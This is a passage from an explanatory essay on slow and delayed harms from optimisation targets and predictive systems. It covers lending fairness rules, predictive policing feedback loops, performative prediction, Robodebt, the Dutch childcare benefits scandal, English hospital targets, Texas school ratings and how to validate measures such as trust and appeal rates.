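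In the simulation, repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points, and defaulting lowers it by 150. A loan therefore raises a borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, the bank expects to profit only when that chance is above four-fifths. A bank that seeks only profit will turn away some people whom a loan would help, but the loans it makes raise the average score in each group.

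Now a regulator requires the bank to lend to the same share of each group. The bank can comply by lending more to the disadvantaged group, lending less to the other, or both. If the disadvantaged group is small, the bank loses less profit by mostly lending more to it than by refusing good customers in the large group. Lending more helps at first, because the next borrowers in line have better than a two-thirds chance of repaying. Once their chance falls below two-thirds, each extra loan does more harm than good on average, and enough of these loans will leave the group's average score lower than before. Liu and colleagues plot this rise and fall against the lending rate and call it the outcome curve.

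"Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning" tested lending rules on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, using a population that was 18% Black and 82% white. Lending to both groups at the same rate lowered the Black group's average score when a default cost the bank four times its profit on a good loan, but not when it cost ten times that profit. Equalising lending rates only among people who would repay did not lower the group's average score in either case.

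The bank in the first case would pass any audit of the rule because its lending rates are equal. The defaults come months or years later and show up as lower scores the next time those borrowers apply. But Liu and colleagues also found conditions under which fairness rules help more than profit-seeking does, and these conditions become more common if the bank has been underestimating the disadvantaged group. The repayment rates came from real data, but the 75 and 150 points were assumptions. The model also assumes that people the bank turns down see no change in their scores on average, so it may miss the harm to someone who needed the loan to keep a job.

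A regulator could instead tell the bank to raise the disadvantaged group's average score as far as possible without giving up more than a set amount of profit. This is the right goal, but pursuing it requires a good forecast of how each loan will affect the borrower.

### Patrols that create their own data

Predictive policing software sends officers where past records suggest they will find crime. In simulations, one such program, PredPol, kept sending officers back to the same neighbourhoods whatever the true level of crime. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) investigates why, using a model simple enough to solve.

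One officer covers two areas. An urn holds red balls for the first area and black balls for the second, and every morning the officer draws a ball, goes to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. The mix of colours is the department's record of where crime happens, and it also sets the odds of where the officer goes next.

Suppose a visit to the first area finds a crime 10% of the time and a visit to the second 11%. An officer who divided visits in proportion to crime would spend about 52% of days in the second area, but in the model the second area eventually gets all the visits. Each visit there adds slightly more balls on average than a visit to the first area, and more balls lead to more visits. The first area's record never gets corrected because officers rarely go there. If the two rates are exactly equal, the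 patrols settle on a split that depends on chance and on the balls that were in the urn at the start.

The same thing happened in a simulation that used estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. The two areas with the most recorded incidents should have split the patrols about 57 to 43, but the simulation sent every patrol to the first area. A police chief would see nothing wrong, because officers would keep finding crime where the software sent them.

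Residents also report crimes, regardless of where officers patrol. Ensign and colleagues found that these reports weaken the feedback loop but don't remove it. In the 10% and 11% example, if residents' reports get half the weight, the paper's formula puts 54% of patrols in the second area, just above the correct 52%. The share rises to 62% if the reports get a tenth of the weight, and to 91% if they get a hundredth. PredPol did worse than the urn and stayed prone to runaway feedback even with many reports from residents.

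Those reports are a form of cooperation. People who have lost trust in the police call them less, and the department then relies more on what its own patrols find. This could remove the data that was keeping the loop in check. The calculation assumes that residents report crime at its true rate in both areas, and Ensign and colleagues suspect that this assumption makes their results look better than they should.

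Ensign and colleagues also propose a fix. The department discards a share of the incidents that patrols find in each area, equal to the share of patrols sent there. If an area gets 90% of patrols, for example, the department discards 90% of the incidents they find in it. The extra visits then no longer inflate the record, and in simulations both the urn and PredPol settled around the correct split. The department needs control over the data that goes into the software, but not access to its inner workings. However, the fix corrects only for where officers go. If officers are also quicker to record an offence in one area than in the other, the corrected record will still be wrong, and Ensign and colleagues warn that the fix might not work once the data no longer reflect true crime.

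A benefits agency that trains a model on its own past reviews could have the same problem, because those reviews contain no information about the claims that nobody chose to review. Reviewing some claims at random would help, but it would also bother people whom the agency has no reason to suspect.

### Performative prediction

Lending and policing are both cases of performative prediction, in which a prediction affects the thing it predicts. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued as early as 1928 that a forecast published with enough authority would change the economy it described. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives two everyday examples. A video site that predicts you will like a video shows it prominently, which makes you more likely to watch it. When a traffic app predicts that a road will be empty, drivers fill the road and the prediction turns out wrong.

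Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data stay the same whichever model is in use. In performative prediction each model, θ, has its own set of data, D(θ), which is what people do once that model is running. The quantity to keep low is then

performative risk = the error of θ on D(θ)

A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that result from its use. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower error even after people had reacted to that other model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data they produce never give a reason to switch to another model. A police department that patrols one area and finds all its crime there is in much the same position.

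Most organisations deal with changing data by retraining their models periodically. If people react weakly enough to changes in the model, and the error measure is well behaved, repeated retraining gets steadily closer to a single stable model. When the reaction is half the maximum permitted strength, each round at least halves the remaining distance. But retraining guarantees only that stability. The agency's yearly tests would show that the model fits current claimants well, and could not show that a different model would have left the agency with more forthcoming claimants.

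A model can also lower its error either by learning, which means predicting the present population better, or by steering, which means changing people until they are easier to predict. A benefits model might become more accurate because claimants with complicated lives had stopped claiming, and the accuracy score would not show whether the improvement came from that or from better modelling.

The basic theory does not fully fit slow harm, because it assumes that a given model always produces the same data, however long it has been running. In the benefits-review example, trust at the same intensity is 76% in the first year and eventually nearly 40%. Researchers have extended the theory in many ways, but an agency that compares data from just before and just after a launch would see only the first part of the change.

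### Why the harm may fade

Full reviews look bad in the benefits-review example partly because of its invented recovery rate. If trust regained 16% of the lost ground each year instead of 10%, a year of full reviews would eventually cost 10 million, the same amount it saves. At 20% it would cost 8 million, and full reviews would remain better than none indefinitely, though a gentler setting would still be better than both. The value assigned to trust matters as much. Full reviews would also be better than none if a point of trust were worth less than 0.25 million a year. Someone who thinks that claimants mostly forget, or that their goodwill saves little money, can therefore accept the whole argument and still expect no great harm.

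People's responses can also turn a harmful rule into a helpful one. *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (Zhang, Tu and colleagues, 2020) models the effects of fairness rules over many rounds of decisions. In each round, an institution accepts or rejects people, who then become more or less qualified for the next. Acceptance might help someone become more qualified, as a first job does, or it might remove the motivation to keep trying. In this model, the same fairness rule can narrow or widen the gap between two groups, depending on which effect is stronger and on how the features that the institution observes differ between the groups.

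The harm in the lending simulation is therefore not a general law, and nobody can tell from the wording of a rule whether it will help. That depends on what people do after being accepted or rejected, which researchers can study. Zhang and colleagues only simulated those reactions, starting from real data. They also proved that under broad conditions the process has at least one resting point, where the share of qualified people stops changing. Decline in such a model need not continue forever, though the resting point might be a poor one, like the invented agency's 40% trust.

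Over long periods, other events may matter more than a system's decisions. Liu and colleagues studied only one round of lending, partly because they thought it plausible that changes in the wider economy would outweigh the effect of who got a loan. Similarly, a recession or a change of government could affect trust in a benefits agency more than the agency's own decisions do. That would make the harm from those decisions less important but also harder to detect.

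Institutions do recover, though perhaps slowly. In *Resilience* (2026), the complexity researcher Frank Schweitzer argues that social systems tend to break down fast and recover slowly, and that peak performance often reduces resilience, as in burnout. His main example of recovery is Switzerland, where 50.3% of voters rejected closer ties with Europe in 1992. Talks with the European Union began two years later and took six years. Free movement of people followed in 2002, and ordinary people noticed an improvement about a decade after that. He says most are now content with the arrangement.

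His curve of Swiss satisfaction is a sketch rather than measured data, and a divided country is very different from a benefits office. Still, the timescale is similar to the one in the example, which assumes that trust never breaks down suddenly and recovers at the same proportional rate throughout. If an agency ended its reviews with trust at 40%, trust would be back above 60% in seven years and at 76% in 22.

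## What happened in welfare, schools and policing

The invented agency's table needed yearly figures for trust and cooperation, which real agencies seldom keep. Evidence about real programmes comes mostly from official inquiries, which can establish what officials knew and when, and from a smaller number of studies that followed people long enough to detect late effects. The inquiries mostly describe fast harm, which people reported early and officials ignored. The follow-up studies provide most of the evidence of slow harm, though some also found that targets had lasting benefits for people.

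### Robodebt

In May 2015 the Australian government adopted a budget package it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Most of the savings were to come from recovering benefits that people had supposedly received by misreporting their earnings, through a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by former judge Catherine Holmes, later investigated it. The Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), traces the idea to staff in the Department of Human Services who knew that ministers wanted savings.

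The department had compared claimants' declared income with employers' tax returns for years, but it treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Each year, officers picked the 20,000 or so files that looked most likely to involve an overpayment, contacted the claimant and, if that didn't resolve the mismatch, asked the employer for details. The new plan covered 866,857 mismatches from three financial years and aimed to involve officers as little as possible. Claimants got a letter telling them to explain the mismatch online. If they didn't reply, or just confirmed the employer's total, the software spread that total evenly across the fortnights in the period.

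Australian law bases benefit on what a person earns in each fortnight, so this averaging could produce a debt that the person did not owe. Suppose a student earns A$26,000 between July and December, loses the job, and claims benefit from January to June. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, the earnings come to A$1,000 a fortnight. The software therefore records A$1,000 of undeclared income in every fortnight when the student had none, and the student is billed for benefit they were entitled to. Averaging is reliable only for people with steady earnings, and most claimants' earnings were irregular.

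Officials knew about the problem before the scheme began. A summary of the Commission's report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet describes an internal analysis from 2014, in which just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff worked out by hand. That year, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, advised that averaging might not be consistent with it. The March 2015 proposal to cabinet ministers didn't mention averaging and said the way officials assessed income would not change.

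The savings estimate was also flawed because it seems to have assumed that hundreds of thousands of mismatches meant a similar number of debts. Officers had already reviewed the most promising files from those years and had probably recovered most of the money. The invented agency's savings curve flattens in the same way.

By September 2016 the department was sending 20,000 letters a week, although only about 40% of people in its pilots had made contact. Staff had left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. By late January 2017 the department had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system. Newspapers carried many stories about debts that were obviously wrong and people who had first heard of theirs from a debt collector. They also reported a young man's suicide. The Commission concluded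 that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at that point, about four months after the full launch, but averaging continued for almost three more years.

Robodebt continued because officials found a way around each warning. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled in several cases that income averaging alone could not prove a debt. Officials corrected those cases, didn't appeal, and went on averaging everyone else's income, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. The Commonwealth Ombudsman accepted a weak legal opinion and reported in April 2017 that the system raised accurate debts from the information available. Ministers then cited that report against critics. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz sent the Department of Social Services draft advice that averaging was not permissible. The department paid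 the bill but never had the advice finalised. In 2019 the Department of Human Services persuaded the Ombudsman to drop a section on legality from a further report. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General had advised against it and while a case was before the Federal Court. Requiring officials to monitor the scheme would have helped little unless they also had to act on what they found.

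Successive budgets included A$4.772 billion in expected savings between 2014–15 and 2021–22. The scheme saved an estimated A$406 million, less than a tenth of that, and cost A$971 million to set up, run, suspend and unwind, so the government lost A$565 million. Part of the cost came from hiring temporary staff to help people who could not manage the online system. In a later version of the scheme, the government raised no debt against about 48% of those who got a first letter. It also repaid A$746 million to some 381,000 people and cancelled a further A$1.751 billion of debts.

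The cost has grown since. On 23 June 2026 a Federal Court judge approved a further settlement of A$548.5 million, on top of an earlier A$112 million settlement that did not account for what the Royal Commission later uncovered. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people will share A$475 million of the new settlement, an average of A$3,800 each, and puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that the payments should arrive before the end of 2026. Parliament passed a law in September to protect them from tax and income tests, as OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) records. Caulfield's *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (2026) reports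 that the company that funded the case is appealing against a decision that halved its A$71 million commission.

Robodebt is often cited as a warning about algorithms, but it is weak evidence about machine optimisation because its software only did long division and did not learn or optimise anything. It is strong evidence of what a savings objective can do to the officials who serve it. Under pressure from a savings target, officials took the unlawful step after colleagues had told them about the legal problem. The harm was fast, severe and visible in individual files. There may have been slow harm too. The Royal Commission heard from people who had lost faith in government, but it didn't measure how common this was, and its witnesses were not typical claimants.

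### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office pays parents an income-based childcare benefit and later recovers any overpayment. From 2004 to 2019, it stopped the benefit for tens of thousands of parents and ordered them to pay back everything they had received, sometimes over the smallest mistake, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). Officials called this the "all or nothing" approach. A parent who had received €10,000 could owe all of it if they could not prove that they had paid a few hundred euros of their own share.

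Two other practices made this worse. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a Dutch House of Representatives inquiry, describes an "80/20" approach, in which officials acted against whole groups of parents and accepted the risk of pursuing innocent ones. The name came from an assumption that about 80% of a suspect group were guilty. Officials could also label a parent's mistake as malice or gross negligence, which barred the parent from getting a payment plan.

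The financial incentive resembled Australia's. *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of a later inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives, found that budget cuts had led agencies to justify enforcement with "business cases", which compared the cost of checks with the money they would recover. The inquiry concluded that these proceeds encouraged agencies to look for more fraud "even where none existed". It also blamed ministers, members of parliament and the courts.

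Software played a larger part here than in Robodebt. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a self-learning model that the tax office used from 2013 to score applications for risk, partly on the basis of nationality. The tax office has admitted giving 11,000 people extra scrutiny because they had a second nationality. But the model only helped decide whom to check. Officials chose which groups to pursue, and the law and its interpretation determined how much parents owed after a mistake. A witness told the inquiry, "They were not automated decisions," according to NL Times' *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal* (2023). A fairer and more accurate model would have sent fewer innocent parents for checks, which matters a great deal, but a parent with one missing receipt would still have owed the full amount.

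Warnings came early in this case too. Officials at the Ministry of Social Affairs wrote in August 2013 that full repayment was a harsh penalty for uninformed parents. The National Ombudsman had been criticising the government's fraud policy since 2010, and in August 2017 published a report on several hundred families whose benefits the tax office had stopped. The country's highest administrative court upheld "all or nothing" until October 2019. Each family's ruin was plain to anyone who looked, so the harm was not slow. But people in power took years to accept that there were thousands of such families, because each case on its own looked like the lawful recovery of money from a careless parent.

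The scandal's effects on its victims are harder to measure than newspaper accounts suggest. Social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes. In 2022, Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, compared affected families with similar ones and found that the scandal had not made child-protection measures more likely on average, although it could not rule this out for particular families. The tax office had tended to pursue people whose lives were already difficult, so the number of removals overstates how many the scandal caused.

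Compensation has gone wrong in the opposite direction. The government expected several thousand victims but paid 44,000 people. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC, which reported that at least 20,000 of them were not really victims and received €30,000 or more each, despite warnings from officials. If that is right, at least €600 million went to the wrong people.

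The later inquiry's chair, van Nispen (2024), said when presenting its report that some victims' confidence in the state could not be repaired. Trust also fell among the wider public. Statistics Netherlands' *Trust in Parliament at 10-year low* reports that only 25% of people had confidence in the lower house of parliament in the last quarter of 2022, the lowest share since the survey began in 2012. The scandal, which had brought down the government in January 2021, may have contributed, but the pandemic also coincided with a loss of trust. *Een longitudinale studie naar het afgenomen vertrouwen gedurende de coronapandemie*, by Snel, Engbersen and colleagues, documented a steep fall in trust in government during the pandemic, from 69% at its start. Nearly 80% of people still had confidence in judges in late 2022, even though the first inquiry had also blamed the courts. These figures do not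 show how much public trust the scandal destroyed.

### Harm scattered across a million claimants

*First, do no harm* (2016), a study by the epidemiologist Ben Barr and colleagues, comes closer to detecting scattered harm from a welfare programme. Between 2010 and 2013, the British government used a stricter test to reassess about a million people on disability benefits. The study compared 149 English local authorities where reassessment proceeded at different speeds. For every 10,000 people reassessed, an area had about six more suicides and 2,700 more reports of mental health problems than its earlier trend would suggest.

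The effect amounts to about one extra suicide in every 1,700 assessments, which no assessor could have noticed. The Department for Work and Pensions rejected the finding, and the study does have a serious limitation, because it uses data about areas and can't show that the people who died had been reassessed. Barr and colleagues adjusted for local economic conditions and found no similar rise among people over working age, which makes a coincidence less likely but doesn't rule it out.

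### Hospital targets in England

From 2001 the English health service published a rating of zero to three stars for each hospital and ambulance trust. The ratings depended heavily on a few targets, mostly for waiting times, and managers of trusts with no stars could lose their jobs. The public policy scholars Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood examined this regime, which they called "targets and terror", in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006).

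They looked for three forms of gaming that researchers had described in Soviet factories. Managers may hold back this year so that next year's target is not too hard. Those already above the required level may let their performance slip to it. Managers may also reach a target by neglecting whatever it leaves out.

Ambulance crews were supposed to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and inspectors found that about a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" their recorded times. Hospitals were supposed to deal with patients within four hours, counted from when they entered the building, so some left patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of meeting that limit.

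The Bristol Eye Hospital met its waiting-time target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. The hospital's waiting-time figures could all have been accurate, since it moved appointments from an unmeasured group to a measured one, just as the four-attribute agency moves resources from care to speed. The harm appeared late and in scattered cases, and it came to light because staff had filled in an incident form for each patient and someone added them up.

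But the targets also did a lot of what ministers wanted. The reported share of patients who spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. Bevan and Hood doubted how much of this was real, since nobody had audited the figures systematically. However, the economist Carol Propper and colleagues (2010) compared England with Scotland, which had no such regime, and found that the English targets did shorten waits for planned treatment. They found no sign that hospitals had shifted effort from less closely monitored work or sent patients home in worse health. Steven Kelman and John Friedman (2009) looked for several forms of gaming around the four-hour target and found a large improvement in waiting times with none of the side effects they tested for.

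The best evidence for the four-hour target comes from *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, by the economists Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye. Under the target, doctors moved on an unusually large number of patients just before the deadline. The economists estimated how long those patients would have waited without the target, and found that it cut their waits by around 20 minutes. It also distorted medical decisions, leading doctors to order more tests and admit more people to wards. Even so, deaths among the affected patients fell by about 14%, apparently because they got treatment sooner.

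Waiting time was a better proxy than many critics assumed, at least in emergency care. Being seen quickly helps people survive, so an emergency department that becomes faster will probably also improve survival, even though nobody set a target for it. At the eye hospital, new and existing patients competed for the same appointments, so faster service for one group meant slower service for the other. Managers at both hospitals were responding to the same national regime.

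The regime could also distract managers from visible harm. A public inquiry led by the barrister Robert Francis (2013) investigated appalling care at Stafford Hospital between 2005 and 2009, when patients were left unwashed and without water. It found that the trust's board had focused on access targets, finances and gaining a more independent status at the expense of acceptable care. Relatives had complained repeatedly, so the harm, like Robodebt's, appeared quickly and managers could have acted on it at once.

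### Texas pupils, followed to the age of 25

Texas began rating its schools by test results in the early 1990s, well before the rest of the United States had to. The economist David Deming and colleagues studied the long-term effects in *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (2016). They used state records to follow five cohorts of pupils, who started high school in the second half of the 1990s, into college and then work.

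A school's rating depended on the share of pupils who passed tests in reading, writing and mathematics, and each large ethnic or income group had to reach the required level. A school that missed the minimum was rated Low-Performing, which brought public embarrassment and possible intervention. Schools with much higher pass rates were rated Recognized. The minimum rose by five percentage points a year, so a school's risk of a Low-Performing rating could change from one cohort to the next even when little about the school had changed. Deming and colleagues used pupils' test scores from before high school to predict each school's chance of each rating, then compared cohorts within the same school that faced different amounts of pressure.

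Pupils at schools in danger of the lowest rating scored higher in mathematics and earned more mathematics credits. They were later more likely to attend college and to finish a four-year degree, and at 25 they earned about 1% more than similar pupils who had faced no such pressure. This effect is larger than it sounds, because it is the average effect of having attended one school at one time, and at 25 graduates usually do not yet earn much more than other people.

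The pressure to earn a Recognized rating had no effect on the average pupil and hurt those with low scores. Schools close to that rating put more of their weakest pupils into special education, which at the time excluded them from the school's result. These pupils were less likely to complete college, and at 25 they earned several hundred dollars a year less than they otherwise would have.

The same measure in the same state led some schools to improve and others to keep their weakest pupils out of the test, probably because the easiest way to raise the pass rate depended on how many pupils were failing. A school where half the pupils are failing can't exempt them all, so it has to teach them something. If only a quarter are failing, exempting a few may be enough.

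This is one of the clearest cases of slow harm from a target. Placing a struggling fifteen-year-old in special education looks like help, and no parent or inspector reading the pupil's file would have seen that the pupil would earn less ten years later. By the time the first results came out in 2013, Texas had replaced the tests twice. Teachers and principals, not software, chose the pupils, and what they did was mostly legal.

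Dropping a measure can also do harm. Wales stopped publishing school league tables in 2001, while England kept them. Simon Burgess, Deborah Wilson and Jack Worth (2013) compared similar schools in the two countries and found that Welsh pupils fell behind by almost two exam grades each, in total across the subjects they took at 16. The loss was concentrated in the lower three-quarters of schools. League tables rank schools on those same exams, so the study can't show whether Welsh pupils gained something the exams don't test.

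### Police stops and schooling

In 2002 the British government set police and prosecutors in England and Wales a target for the number of offences they brought to justice. A reprimand for a child who had stolen sweets counted as much as a conviction for rape, and was much easier to get. The number of children entering the justice system for the first time rose to about 110,000 in 2006–07. Ministers shifted the emphasis towards serious crime in 2008, and by 2012–13 the number was below 30,000. Other policies changed in those years too, but better behaviour by children is unlikely to explain the whole fall.

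Giving a child a record may do lasting damage. Lesley McAra and Susan McVie run a study that has followed about 4,300 young people in Edinburgh since they started secondary school in 1998. In 2007 they reported that those the authorities had drawn furthest into the youth justice system were less likely to stop offending than others with similar histories. Matching on history can't remove every difference between people, and the Scottish system differs from the English one.

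A study of policing in New York has a stronger research design. From 2003, under a programme called Operation Impact, the city's police department chose high-crime areas as "impact zones" and sent in many extra officers, many of them straight from the academy, who stopped and questioned people on the street. In *Aggressive Policing and the Educational Performance of Minority Youth*, the sociologist Joscha Legewie and the legal scholar Jeffrey Fagan (2019) studied the programme using school records for more than 250,000 pupils aged 9 to 15. Because areas became impact zones at different times, they could compare changes in test scores where a surge had begun with changes where it had not.

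The surges lowered the scores of Black boys, and the effect grew with age to a little over a tenth of a standard deviation at 15. Legewie and Fagan found no clear effect on Black girls or Hispanic pupils. Officers stopped Black teenage boys far more than the other groups, which fits the explanation that the stops themselves lowered the scores. In a separate working paper, the economists Andrew Bacher-Hicks and Elijah de la Campa (2020) used the movement of police commanders between precincts and found that pupils who lived under commanders who favoured stops were later less likely to finish high school and go to college.

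John MacDonald, Jeffrey Fagan and Amanda Geller (2016) found that the impact zones reduced crime, but that most of the extra stops, which officers made on vague grounds such as "furtive movements", contributed little to the reduction. If that is right, the city could have achieved most of the reduction without those stops, which weakens the argument that safer streets were worth a small fall in test scores. In 2013 a federal judge ruled that the department's stop-and-frisk practices were unconstitutional.

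Operation Impact therefore caused both slow harm, which appeared only in school records, and fast harm, which the people being searched had complained about for years. Managers' statistics drove the operation, because precinct commanders had to defend their figures at regular meetings under a system called CompStat, and recorded stops were convenient proof of activity.

Evidence about patrol software is thinner. In Los Angeles, Jeffrey Brantingham, Matthew Valasik and George Mohler (2018) analysed a trial in which officers were randomly assigned to follow the PredPol program's predictions on some days and human analysts' maps on others. Each ethnic group's share of arrests was about the same on both kinds of day. Brantingham and Mohler helped to found the company behind PredPol, but the random assignment makes the result hard to dismiss. Still, the trial doesn't rule out the runaway patrols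 that appear in simulations, because it compared software with analysts day by day in the same districts and can't show where either would lead if used alone for five years.

### Whether people stop calling the police

If police misconduct makes people less willing to report crime, a department's crime figures may improve as its relations with the public get worse. The most cited evidence comes from Milwaukee, where off-duty officers beat a Black man named Frank Jude in October 2004 and a newspaper reported the beating in February 2005. In *Police Violence and Citizen Crime Reporting in the Black Community* (2016), the sociologists Matthew Desmond, Andrew Papachristos and David Kirk analysed emergency calls before and after the article, adjusting for crime and earlier patterns of calls. They estimated that residents made about 22,200 fewer calls than expected in the year after the article,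 and that more than half of the shortfall was in Black neighbourhoods.

Michael Zoorob reanalysed the data in *Do Police Brutality Stories Reduce 911 Calls?* (2020). The original result depended on an extreme value in the last week of data, 47 weeks after the article. Without that week, the same model showed no statistically significant effect on total calls or on calls about violent crime. Zoorob's plots of the raw numbers showed no fall in calls, and neither did methods that focus on the weeks around the article. Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk stood by their conclusion in a reply published alongside his paper.

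Zoorob's point about the last week is damaging, because a finding about thousands of people over a year should not depend on one week. His other tests are less decisive, because comparing the weeks around an event can reveal a sudden drop but not a gradual loss of confidence. However, a model flexible enough to detect a gradual decline can also be misled by a few odd weeks. The Milwaukee data probably can't settle whether the story reduced calls, and they do not justify a confident claim that it led to 22,200 fewer.

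Another weakness of counting calls is that they also fall when crime falls. In *Community Engagement with Law Enforcement after High-Profile Acts of Police Violence* (2025), the economist Desmond Ang and colleagues addressed this by using data from microphones that detect gunshots whether or not anybody rings the police. They calculated the number of calls per detected shot in eight American cities. After a police officer murdered George Floyd in Minneapolis in May 2020, the ratio fell sharply in white neighbourhoods as well as others, and it stayed low for months.

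This is better evidence than Milwaukee's, though it comes from an exceptional event, during a pandemic and the largest protests in decades. Some of the extra shots may have been fireworks, which were unusually common that summer and can register as gunfire on the microphones. The officer's conviction in April 2021 did little to bring the calls back.

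## Deciding which harms belong in the objective, and who decides

Managers at the Bristol Eye Hospital presumably cared whether their existing patients kept their sight, but their target covered only new patients. Whoever writes an objective decides which harms will count, often without noticing. Decision analysts have a method for listing those harms deliberately, and social scientists have ways of testing whether a measure fits what it stands for, but both help less if the wrong people draw up the list.

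### From a purpose to a list of measures

The decision analyst Ralph Keeney thought that most people start a decision by comparing the options in front of them. In *Value-Focused Thinking* (1992), he advised them to work out what they want first and then look for options. For example, an agency deciding which fraud model to buy could first ask what benefit reviews are for. It may find that a clearer claim form would do more good than any model.

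People begin by listing whatever they care about in the decision, including what they are afraid of, and then ask why each item matters. More reviews matter because they find mistakes, and finding mistakes matters because claimants should get the right amount, so reviews are only a means. Goals that matter for their own sake go into a hierarchy, with broad ones at the top and specific ones beneath them, and each specific goal gets a measure. The invented benefits agency might end up with this:

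| Broad goal | Specific goal | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Pay people what they are owed | Fewer overpayments | Pounds overpaid |
| | Fewer underpayments | Pounds underpaid |
| Keep the burden low | Less time spent on reviews | Hours per claimant |
| | Less distress | None agreed |
| Treat people fairly | Give real reasons | Share of letters stating the fact that decided the case |
| | Put mistakes right | Days from appeal to corrected payment |
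| Keep people's cooperation | Claimants report changes | Share of changes reported within a month |

Reported savings cover only the first row. The last row is debatable, because if cooperation matters only as a means of keeping payments accurate, the first two rows already include it. But a loss of cooperation would take years to show up in those rows, which is a good reason to measure it separately.

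People are bad at listing what they want. Samuel Bond, Kurt Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked people to write down their objectives for an important decision and then showed them a longer list. Participants had left out nearly half of the objectives they then recognised as their own, and they rated the missing ones almost as important as the ones they had listed. An official who drafts a target quickly and alone will probably do no better.

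A recent application comes from Ruhr University Bochum in Germany, which uses about as much energy as 12,000 households and wants to stop burning fossil fuels. In *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026) interviewed eleven people from different groups in the university about their objectives, arranged the objectives in a hierarchy and gave each at least one measure. They then used a computer model to generate 691 workable energy systems that differed in ways those people cared about, and ranked the systems by each person's preferences. Energy modellers usually vary the technology without asking anyone about their objectives, so the options may differ in ways that don't matter to the people who have to choose.

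The method requires estimating how much each component, such as a particular technology, adds to each measure. Engineers can estimate a heat pump's emissions, but nobody has a comparable figure for how much a badly worded review letter reduces trust.

### What a trust survey or an appeal rate measures

Social scientists call trust a construct, meaning that they cannot observe it directly and have to infer it from things they can observe. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that many harms from automated decisions arise because developers treat the measure as the construct itself. They recommend testing a measure in two ways before using it.

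The first test is reliability, meaning that a measure gives similar results when what it is meant to measure has not changed. One New York teacher with 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 on a model of teaching effectiveness and 96 the following year. Universal Credit had a similar fault. It counted wages over monthly periods starting from the date of the claim, so someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefit. Jacobs and Wallach point out that the developers could have found this fault by moving the start date and checking whether the result changed.

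The second test is construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures what people think it does. It has seven aspects, and the table applies them to two measures that the invented agency might use for its standing with claimants.

| Aspect | Question | Trust survey | Appeal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | A 30-point jump in a month does not | A large office with no appeals does not |
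| Content | Does it cover the whole construct and nothing else? | One question cannot separate competence from good faith | It misses people who never learned they could appeal |
| Convergent | Does it agree with established measures? | Compare it with long interviews | Compare it with errors found by rechecking files |
| Discriminant | Is it picking up something else? | Perhaps dislike of the government | Perhaps the length of the form |
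| Predictive | Does it predict related facts? | Do trusting claimants report changes? | Do offices with few appeals make fewer errors? |
| Hypothesis | Does it support what researchers believe about the construct? | Claimants who had a chance to speak should score higher | Appeals should rise after an unfair rule |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Staff may coach claimants | Staff may discourage appeals |

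The appeal rate is a poor measure of whether decisions are right. A low rate may mean that they are, that people do not know they can appeal, or that they have given up. If South Africa's appeals really fail 99% of the time, sensible applicants would not appeal, and the rate would fall without any decision getting better. A high rate may be a good sign, because people appeal when they expect someone to listen. Rechecking a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed would help tell these cases apart.

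A trust survey is better but can still mislead, because it usually reaches only current claimants. Suppose 60 of 100 claimants trust the agency and 20 of the other 40 stop claiming. Trust among the remaining claimants rises from 60% to 75%, although nobody has changed their mind. Even a perfect survey would measure only descriptive legitimacy, meaning whether people accept the agency.

Fairness is harder to measure because people disagree about what it is. Jacobs and Wallach think that many technical disputes over fairness formulas are really disputes about values, which the mathematics hides from the people affected. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) gives an example of how much the formula matters, using agencies that serve the highest-priority category first and work down until the money runs out. Suppose two groups have 100 people each,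 and 40 from the first group but only 2 from the second are in the top category. With 121 places, 70% of the first group and 51% of the second can expect help. With 21 places, the figures are 20% and 1%. The first group's chance of getting help has gone from about 1.4 times the second group's to 20 times, but the gap is 19 percentage points in both cases, so an agency that reported only the gap would conclude that the cuts had not affected fairness.

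Poor validity can also be a reason not to build a system. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) turns these ideas into questions for an agency to discuss before it decides whether a predictive tool suits the job.

### When cost stands in for need

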